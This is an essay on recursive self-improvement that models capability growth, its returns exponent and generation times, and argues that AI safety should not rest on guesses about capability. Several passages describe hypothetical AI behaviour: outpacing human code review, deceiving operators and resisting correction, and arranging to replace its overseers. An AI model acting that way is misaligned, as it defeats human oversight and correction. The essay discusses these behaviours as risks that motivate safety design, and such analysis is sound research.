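# Self-Improving AI and Unforeseen Capability: Designing Agents That Are Trustworthy at Any Level of Intelligence

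## The claim and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build the next ones. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about it since the 1950s, and AI companies have now begun to pursue it. Nobody knows how capable the final system would be. Some researchers therefore argue that AI systems should be designed so that their safety does not depend on a guess about how capable they will become.

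An invented case illustrates the paper's concern. Suppose a company lets an AI system write changes to the software that trains its next models, and two engineers read each change before it runs. To test this safeguard, the company mixes a hundred harmful changes in with the ordinary ones, each about as subtle as the system could make it. The engineers catch ninety-seven, and the company approves the arrangement. Over the next year the changes work as intended. Each new model takes over the work from the one before, until the model writing the changes is a far better programmer than either engineer. Everyone still follows the approved procedure, and the engineers read every line. But the trial measured whether they could spot what a weaker programmer could hide, and nobody has tested whether they can spot what the current model could hide.

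The engineers could refuse whatever they do not understand, but the game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people in their position would keep refusing. He compares them to a judge who has to rule on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He reasons that if experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a setting they know well, people will find it hard to disagree when a superhuman AI argues that an even more capable one is safe.

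### Agents, capability and trust

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some objective. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) starts with a thermostat, which is about the simplest case of goal-directed behaviour. It turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers a room towards 73. A more sophisticated agent has a picture of the world as it is and a picture of the world it aims for, and it picks actions by predicting which will lead from one to the other. An agent's objective, in this sense, is what its choices actually steer towards, which may differ from what its developers intended.

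A system's capability level is how well it performs across tasks, including tasks that its developers have not tested, so a test score is only evidence of that level. Unforeseen capability is capability above the level that the developers' safety measures assumed. The company in the example may have predicted its models' progress to the month and budgeted for it, but the capability was still unforeseen in this sense because nobody re-examined the assumptions behind the code review.

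In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They add in a footnote that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, since they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals. Many people now also use the word "aligned" for weaker systems.

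Trustworthiness is a weaker requirement than alignment. An agent is trustworthy if it is harmless because of its goals rather than its limitations, even if it does no one any good. Suppose one program would empty a bank account if it could get past the password, and another would not take the money even if it could. As long as the password holds, neither does any damage, and an observer who watched both for a month might not be able to tell them apart, but only the second is trustworthy. Yudkowsky turned this distinction into a constraint on designers, who may not use solutions that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information. He wrote that such solutions might work very well for a while but "will fail utterly in the long term".

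### Three things called self-improvement

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group's task was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and it soon found that it had to settle what the phrase meant. Does it apply when people still do some of the steps? What if the AI does everything except buy the hardware and approve its own proposals? People use "self-improvement" for at least three arrangements, which raise different problems.

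In the mildest form of self-improvement, AI is a tool that speeds up human researchers by writing code and running experiments. People choose what to try and which results go into the next model. Conitzer thinks this already seems true. Because people still make these decisions, they have a natural point at which to stop the process, if they understand what they are looking at.

In a different arrangement, an AI designs its successor. In Conitzer's own definition, one AI system designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. As an ordinary user, he got an AI to train a small language model from scratch with a single prompt, though the result was far weaker than the AI that made it. Because the successor is a separate system, its developers can in principle examine it before deploying it, but they also have to ask whether it has the same objective as its maker, since nothing guarantees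 that.

An AI can also edit itself. Because the system being changed is already in use, there may be no pause between versions in which to examine it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort current systems by the layer they modify. Some rewrite only their prompt, the text that instructs the model. Others build up a memory or a library of skills. Others change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or the scaffolding code, which is the ordinary software that controls when the model is called and what happens to its output.

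Not all self-improvement is recursive. An agent that rewrites its own prompt until it books flights more reliably has improved itself, but it is no better at improving AI. Zhang and colleagues borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level is self-modification without improvement, as in a computer virus that alters its code to escape detection. "Weak" self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. "Strong" self-improvement raises the ability to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

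Their standard concerns what a system does on its own. Here, recursive self-improvement also covers cases where humans do part of the work, as long as AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round. All three arrangements can meet that condition. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which each gain makes the next come faster, so that years of progress take months or less. Conitzer notes that recursive self-improvement could also fizzle out, leaving somewhat better AI of much the same kind.

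### The argument

The reasoning from self-improvement to the design rule has four premises.

1. Improvement feeds back. A more capable AI system is better at AI research, and so helps to produce a system more capable than itself.
2. No one can forecast with confidence what capability level the process will reach.
3. A safety measure that assumes a certain capability level can fail above that level.
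4. Such a failure may be impossible to correct.

Conclusion: an agent's safety should not depend on its capability level.

The feedback premise is that capability increases with each round of self-improvement. It does not specify how fast, so it does not require an intelligence explosion. A process that gains a little in each round can still exceed the capability level a safety measure was designed for, though it would take longer.

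The premise about forecasting is that people may have a best guess, which may even be right, but they cannot be confident enough in it to build on it. The FAR.AI working group illustrates this. Its members filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, which Conitzer did not think was a joke. He attributes this range to the members having different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a supercharged version of present AI that hacks systems and proves theorems with ease but mostly stays inside computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms that people can follow. It is also possible to imagine AI that understands the world through concepts humans do not have, so that asking for their approval would be like asking a dog whether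 the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Hardened computer networks are a sensible defence in the supercharged scenario but largely irrelevant in the one with the alien concepts. The premise about safety measures generalizes this observation. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a small physical example, an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. An evolutionary search program was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have found that solution, because the simulation would have contained no nearby computers. A safety measure also contains a model, usually unwritten, of what the system can do, and a stronger search has more ways to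 act outside that model.

Whether anyone can repair the damage depends partly on the agent. Soares and Fallenstein argue that more resources help with nearly any goal, so most goals would give a superintelligent agent reasons to deceive its operators and resist attempts to change it. They also assume that early systems will contain mistakes. The premise therefore concerns mistakes that remove the means of correcting mistakes, and does not require developers to be perfect. Yudkowsky required "zero nonrecoverable errors" of the first system to surpass human level.

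The conclusion is a rule about what designers should do, but none of the premises contains a "should". Yudkowsky supplied the missing step with an analogy from engineering. A conservative financial planner for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer for the same bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a forecaster can reasonably think rapid self-improvement unlikely while a designer prepares for it. (Yudkowsky thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so for him the two attitudes agreed.) The rule allows locks, code review and capability tests, but it requires a design that stays safe if they fail.

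### From Good to 2026

The idea is older than most of the field. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects early statements of it in a timeline, including a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size for automata. A machine below that size can build only machines simpler than itself, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing more complex ones. Ten years later, the British statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to intelligence. He said that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

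Good's best-known statement comes from Good (1966), a paper that later authors usually date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make". As an article on Gizmodo points out, writers who quote this line often drop its proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His proviso concerns the machine's disposition and sets no limit on its powers, which is close to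 the conclusion above.

By 1970 Good had explained why a ceiling would not be enough. Some people had proposed being ready to cut the machine's power. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to keep checking its "motivation", as they should with politicians.

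Yudkowsky made this into a design programme in a book-length document of 2001, written at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He had in mind a "seed AI", a system that its programmers design for self-improvement from the start. His most telling example is Eurisko, a program that never became dangerous. It was a new kind of system when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat first switched it on, and Yudkowsky thought there was a tiny but real chance that it would improve itself without limit. Nothing in its design would have guided that process, and the only safeguard was that it turned out to be impossible. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists took seriously a remote chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and eventually wrote a paper to rule it out. Arbital's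 *Omnipotence test for AI safety* makes the most extreme version of the same demand, counting it as a bug if an agent might act destructively when given unlimited power.

The institute's 2014 agenda was drier and more mathematical. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. They held that no amount of testing alone could establish that an agent would do so, and that developers would also need a formal account of why the system should behave well. They allowed that smarter-than-human AI might be decades away, but presented their problems as worth solving whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

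Twelve years later, Conitzer describes companies advertising recursive self-improvement. One start-up, named Recursive, promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website, and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, has resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that it and OpenAI are racing towards the same thing. Conitzer asks whether there might be a way to make the outcome good "regardless of the level" of what emerges, an old question that has become more urgent. The answer he hears most often from safety-minded people in and around the companies is to have AI do the alignment research. He considers that better than nothing if the process is going to start anyway. But aligning the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work humans did, and he doubts that they can do it well while they understand so little about the scenarios it would have to cover.

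## How improvements feed back into the ability to improve

An AI system can become more capable with each round of self-improvement without the rounds coming any faster. A more capable system is better at AI research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

### The growth equation

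Economists often put the question into a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability level, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, determines how strongly the rate of improvement depends on current capability. If r is 0, capability rises at a constant rate, however capable the system already is. If r is 1, a system with twice the capability improves twice as fast. If r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

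Suppose a system takes one year to double its capability. The next doubling requires twice the gain, but the system improves at 2^r times the speed, so it takes 2^(1−r) years. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes about 1.4 years and the third takes two. Progress continues, but it falls further behind exponential growth. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, the doublings take a year, then about eight and a half months, then six months, then about four. Infinitely many of these doublings would take a total of only about three years and five months. On a graph, capability would rise ever more steeply toward a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote or a singularity.

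In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford, treats such a curve as a description that may fit for a while. Using it doesn't require believing in infinite capability, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. World population followed a curve of this kind for a very long time. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, its percentage growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of people alive, which corresponds to an r of 2. The curve stopped fitting when birth rates fell.

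The equation also requires a measure of capability, and researchers have not agreed on one. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially if one measures their odds of beating a fixed opponent. So r can change with the choice of scale. Ord shows that the asymptote is usually less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity grows past every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The exceptions are scales on which a score can become infinite while the underlying ability stays ordinary. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete, and an infinite score would mean only that the model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

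### Jones's model of research

Most recent estimates of r start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It describes how fast a society adds to its stock of technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is now the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort and the extra time that people in large teams spend coordinating, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. If λ is 0.7, they produce about 1.6 times as much. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

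With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1−β. Because β is greater than zero, this exponent is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exponent has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth has required more and more research effort. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because it supported an exponentially growing population, which supplied the extra researchers.

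AI could supply them much faster. Suppose every researcher is an AI system as good as a human one, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, then L = CA. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

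If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, so the extra researchers from each gain in efficiency must more than make up for the next one's greater difficulty. With the invented values λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3, and each doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

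AI does all of the research in both cases. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns could still prevent it.

Ord notes that in this derivation the number of AI researchers grows, but each remains only as good as a human researcher, so he calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He thinks the derivation may understate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that would bring larger gains.

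### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the central unknown in how intelligence improves itself the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system can use its thinking to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers, and the return is how much more thinking these let it do.

His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases other neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one successor, and dies away if it leads to fewer. Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross this threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, so the team put in neutron-absorbing rods beforehand to prevent it. They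 then drew one rod out a few inches at a time until each neutron averaged 1.0006 successors. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by the value they imply for the equivalent number. A value below one means an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, and if designing minds is like that, millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve little more than one. A value slightly above one means an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would join that economy and gradually raise its growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that the world economy would then take between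 a month and a year to double.

A value far above one would mean an intelligence explosion, the view Yudkowsky himself defended. He argued that humans have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers made people richer and better informed but did not make their neurons run faster, whereas an AI could improve the machinery it thinks with. He also argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from one early human species to the next. This is very weak evidence about software, and he called his own short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

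An AI agent pursuing an objective will look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, unless its preferences rule that out. This difference from the reactor, whose uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out, matters for safety.

The reactor's average of 1.0006 included neutrons that came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. These were about 0.6 per cent of the total, and without them the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Their delay also slowed the reaction. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The feedback would have been just as strong, but each round would have taken far less time.

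### Generation time

The generation time is the time one full round of improvement takes, from one system to its successor. The growth equation omits it and treats improvement as continuous. But a new AI system has to be designed and trained before it can contribute to the next one. Ord shows that once a growth model includes these steps, a vertical asymptote becomes much harder to reach.

If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains. For example, if a system with capability A adds A² in each round, the continuous equation would have r = 2 and a vertical asymptote. In discrete rounds, capability starting at 10 grows to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million, which is faster than any exponential but has no asymptote.

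Modellers could easily overlook growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, because in the equation with A^r all faster-than-exponential growth ends in one. Ord finds exceptions even among continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A log(A). This equation could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows and they can use more of one another's work. Such growth occurs in only a narrow band of continuous equations, but with discrete generations it is the normal outcome whenever capability grows faster than exponentially.

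In a simple example, capability starts at 1 and doubles with each new system, and the first generation takes three months. Keeping the gain the same in every generation isolates the effect of timing.

| Time since the start | Every generation takes three months | Each generation takes half as long as the last | Generations halve, but never take less than 0.75 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
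| 4.5 months | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5.25 months | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 4 | no finite value | 16 |
| 12 months | 16 | – | 4,096 |

If every generation takes the same amount of time, growth is exponential. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the generations take 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit within six months. If no generation can take less than 0.75 months, or a little over three weeks, growth accelerates in the same way until it reaches that minimum. After that it is exponential, at four times the original pace.

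Ord proves that there is an asymptote exactly when capability grows without limit over the rounds and the generation times add up to a finite total. Capability does not have to double each round. If each new system in the middle column added just one unit of capability, the total would still pass every finite level by the sixth month. It is also not enough for the generation times to shrink towards zero. Generations of 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on become arbitrarily short, but their total has no limit, so there is no asymptote.

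The mathematician Ray Solomonoff used the same reasoning in 1985. He supposed that AIs took over the research that keeps computer speeds doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the AIs would then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then the next in six months, and so on, so that computer speed would become infinite after four years. But faster chips also have to be made in factories, which would not work twice as fast just because the AIs did.

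Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding code in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Trying a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and building a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. In the process he sketches, progress starts at the exponential pace of human research and speeds up as AI shortens the generations. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster, until it levels off as capability approaches some ceiling.

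Even a faster exponential could be dangerous. Ord says that if AI research ran at ten times its present speed, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's progress. In the example with a minimum generation time, capability after a year was 256 times higher than it would have been with fixed generations, but the engineers reviewing code would have had the same twelve months to adapt.

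### Compute limits and lossy self-improvement

When L = CA replaced human researchers with AI, it left out the computing power, or compute, needed to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments. They might choose better experiments and so need fewer, but nobody knows how far this could make up for limited compute. Two economists tried to estimate this from the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

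Training has a similar problem, because some improvements to algorithms help large models more than small ones. One study in the same review estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main stage of training, amounted to a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until someone built enough chips to take advantage of them, and an explosion confined to software would stall. But perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

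Progress can also stall because AI is good at only part of the job. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost no compute. Total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until the other process also needs less compute. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of using its Claude models in its own research, reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has already become a bottleneck.

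Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) offer a reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using an economic model with a second loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they automate all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks is much of what the two sides disagree about. Ord's objection to continuous models also applies to the singularity, though not necessarily to the rapid growth that comes before it. The economic loop is slower than the software loop, because building a data centre takes longer than changing a program.

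Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a broader objection in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing new ones, but he expects so much friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One source of friction is that agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. When Lambert was a doctoral student, there was great excitement about AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He says over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last few percentage points of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

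Another drag on progress is that few people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day, even though a researcher with three or four agents gets much more done. Lambert expects the models to hit the same limit before long. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In Jones's terms, this is duplicated effort, and it suggests that λ could be lower for AI researchers than for human ones, who went to different universities. Lambert adds that people will keep arguing over who gets the chips, though he considers this a smaller drag.

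Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from brilliant ideas. Inventions like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Claude is already good at the work in between, so even if humans always had to choose the direction, each of them could direct far more work. Anthropic also suspects that research judgement is an ability like any other, which models lack for a time and then acquire.

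The company's evidence on judgement is suggestive but mixed. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the human had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. But the staff had chosen these moments because the human had done badly. On 127 others where the human's move was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

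Another of Anthropic's experiments could support either side. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and designed all the experiments themselves. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is roughly what Lambert would predict for a task with a single score.

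These objections are reasons to expect a lower r, a longer generation time or an early plateau, but none of them shows that the loop is broken.

### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. On one standard test, models try to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as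 fast.

These figures are for carrying out research, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals. A model could write all of a company's code while people still made every important decision about what to build. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

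Cunningham and colleagues use that survey to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. This is the condition that r is greater than 1, stated in a form that might be measurable. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed one.

- **The return to research** is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips devoted to research, which gives a value of about 1. In Jones's model this is λ divided by β.
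- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. In practice, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
- **The response of research effort to capability** is how much more research gets done for each additional point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence about it.

Given the other values, the last one has to be at least 0.15 for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

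The economists estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, that is the compound gain per point. On these numbers, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to about 0.6 per cent more research effort, less than the 1 per cent needed.

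The 9 per cent figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. It relies on self-reports from staff, and speeding up people's tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, since experiments still take time. But it is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

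The threshold is no more certain, and a small error in r can change a forecast a lot. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the economists also cite an estimate of ten times, which covers all stages of development. If only that figure is changed, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Two of the economists work at METR, and in a note there they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of them overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a rapid and prolonged acceleration.

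People who work on AI disagree as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, before much of the progress described above. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited compute came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

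Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate. Neither group is a random sample, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, interviewed 25, and found ten of those 25 through personal connections and recommendations.

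Outsiders may find it harder to settle the matter as the models improve. Half of the 20 researchers with a clear view on the question expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues list more figures that companies could safely publish, including how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research budget between people, experiments and AI labour.

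## Why the capability reached may exceed the capability expected

Cunningham and colleagues found that changing one uncertain figure turned a loop that dies down into one that sustains itself. A developer who must plan with such uncertain figures will pick a likely path and build safeguards with some margin above it. Capability can exceed that margin in several ways, most of which do not require an intelligence explosion.

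### Fast, discontinuous and unexpected growth

Growth in capability is fast if a lot of it happens in a short time. It is discontinuous if it skips the levels in between, and unexpected if it differs from what people predicted. Growth can have any one of these properties without the others.

Once Fermi's reactor passed its threshold, the neutron count doubled 14 times in 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000. This growth was fast, but it was also continuous and expected, since Fermi had announced it beforehand.

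If a company replaces its customer-service model with a slightly better one every January, capability grows discontinuously. Customers get a different system overnight, but the change is small and everyone knows the date.

Slow, smooth growth can also be unexpected. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system's capability is about to level off, but it keeps rising by 3 per cent a year. After 20 years, it is 80 per cent above the forecast.

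Here, capability is unforeseen when it exceeds what the safety measures assumed, so the last case counts and the first two may not. Much of the debate has instead been about speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the speed of takeoff as the time between the first AI of roughly human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. Someone could correctly predict that this will take ten years and still be badly wrong about how capable AI will be in year four. Speed matters mainly because a faster takeoff leaves less time to discover the error.

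### Small differences in the returns exponent

One source of error is the returns exponent, r. Suppose the constant k in the growth equation is 1 and capability also starts at 1. Three values of r give these results:

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

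At time 1, the lowest figure is about 8 per cent below the middle one and the highest is about 12 per cent above it. No one can measure AI capability that precisely. By time 4, the highest is 165 times the lowest.

The table understates the forecaster's difficulty because it assumes that k is known. In practice, forecasters would choose k to fit the data. If they choose it separately for each curve, so that all three start at 1 and reach 2.7 at time 1, the curves become even harder to tell apart. At time 0.5, the other two differ from the exponential by only about 2.5 per cent. Yet by time 4 the three curves have reached about 24, 55 and 637.

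Ord calls the behaviour of these feedback loops "exquisitely sensitive" near the borderline. He also thinks that even perfect measurements would not settle whether capability heads for a vertical asymptote, because that depends on the whole relationship between capability and growth, including at levels that no system has reached. Returns that are high now could collapse later, and poor returns could recover. An r above 1 over some range is therefore only weak evidence for an explosion.

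A rising growth rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is extremely fast but finite at every date, so there would be no singularity, though someone relying on the simple growth equation might expect one. Ord would also want to know how r has been changing and how much further the generation time could fall.

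Early data say just as little about where growth will stop. The standard equation for growth with a ceiling is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. The second term is tiny at first and takes over as A approaches K. Take k = 1, a starting capability of 1, and two possible ceilings, 100 and 10,000. At time 1 capability is about 2.7 in both cases. At time 8 it is 97 in one and about 2,300 in the other.

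Ord lists several possible limits on an intelligence explosion. Silicon chips and neural networks each have a best possible design. The training data may lack whole kinds of information, especially things that people know but can't put into words. Or the process may stall because of a flaw in the AI that started it. He notes that discussions sometimes tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, when it could stop far short of them. This is a reason to doubt the more extravagant forecasts, but it isn't enough to produce a better estimate.

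### Thresholds

Even a forecaster with good data on every level so far can miss a point at which behaviour changes, which is the lesson Yudkowsky drew from the reactor.

Before the reactor reached its threshold, the neutron count did not simply stay low. Each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further, the count climbed and then levelled off. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose stray neutrons keep entering the pile, and each leads on average to k successors, where k now stands for the reactor's multiplication number. Those lead to k² more, and so on. The total for each stray neutron is

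1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.9, the total is 10. If k is 0.99, it is 100, and if k is 0.999, it is 1,000. While k stays below 1, a small pull on the rod therefore makes the count settle at a higher level. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the count keeps rising.

Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the graph would keep climbing. An observer with only the graph would have expected it to level off again, as it had after every previous pull. Yudkowsky remarks that if Fermi had trusted the graph, or had kept adding bricks out of curiosity, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger.

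The example of Fermi's uranium pile proves that a smooth change in the input can produce a change in the kind of output. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he does not intend it as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate the threshold before anyone had seen a pile cross it. Nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well, and Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to work out in advance when an AI would cross the equivalent point. He hoped only for answers to cruder questions, such as whether such a point exists.

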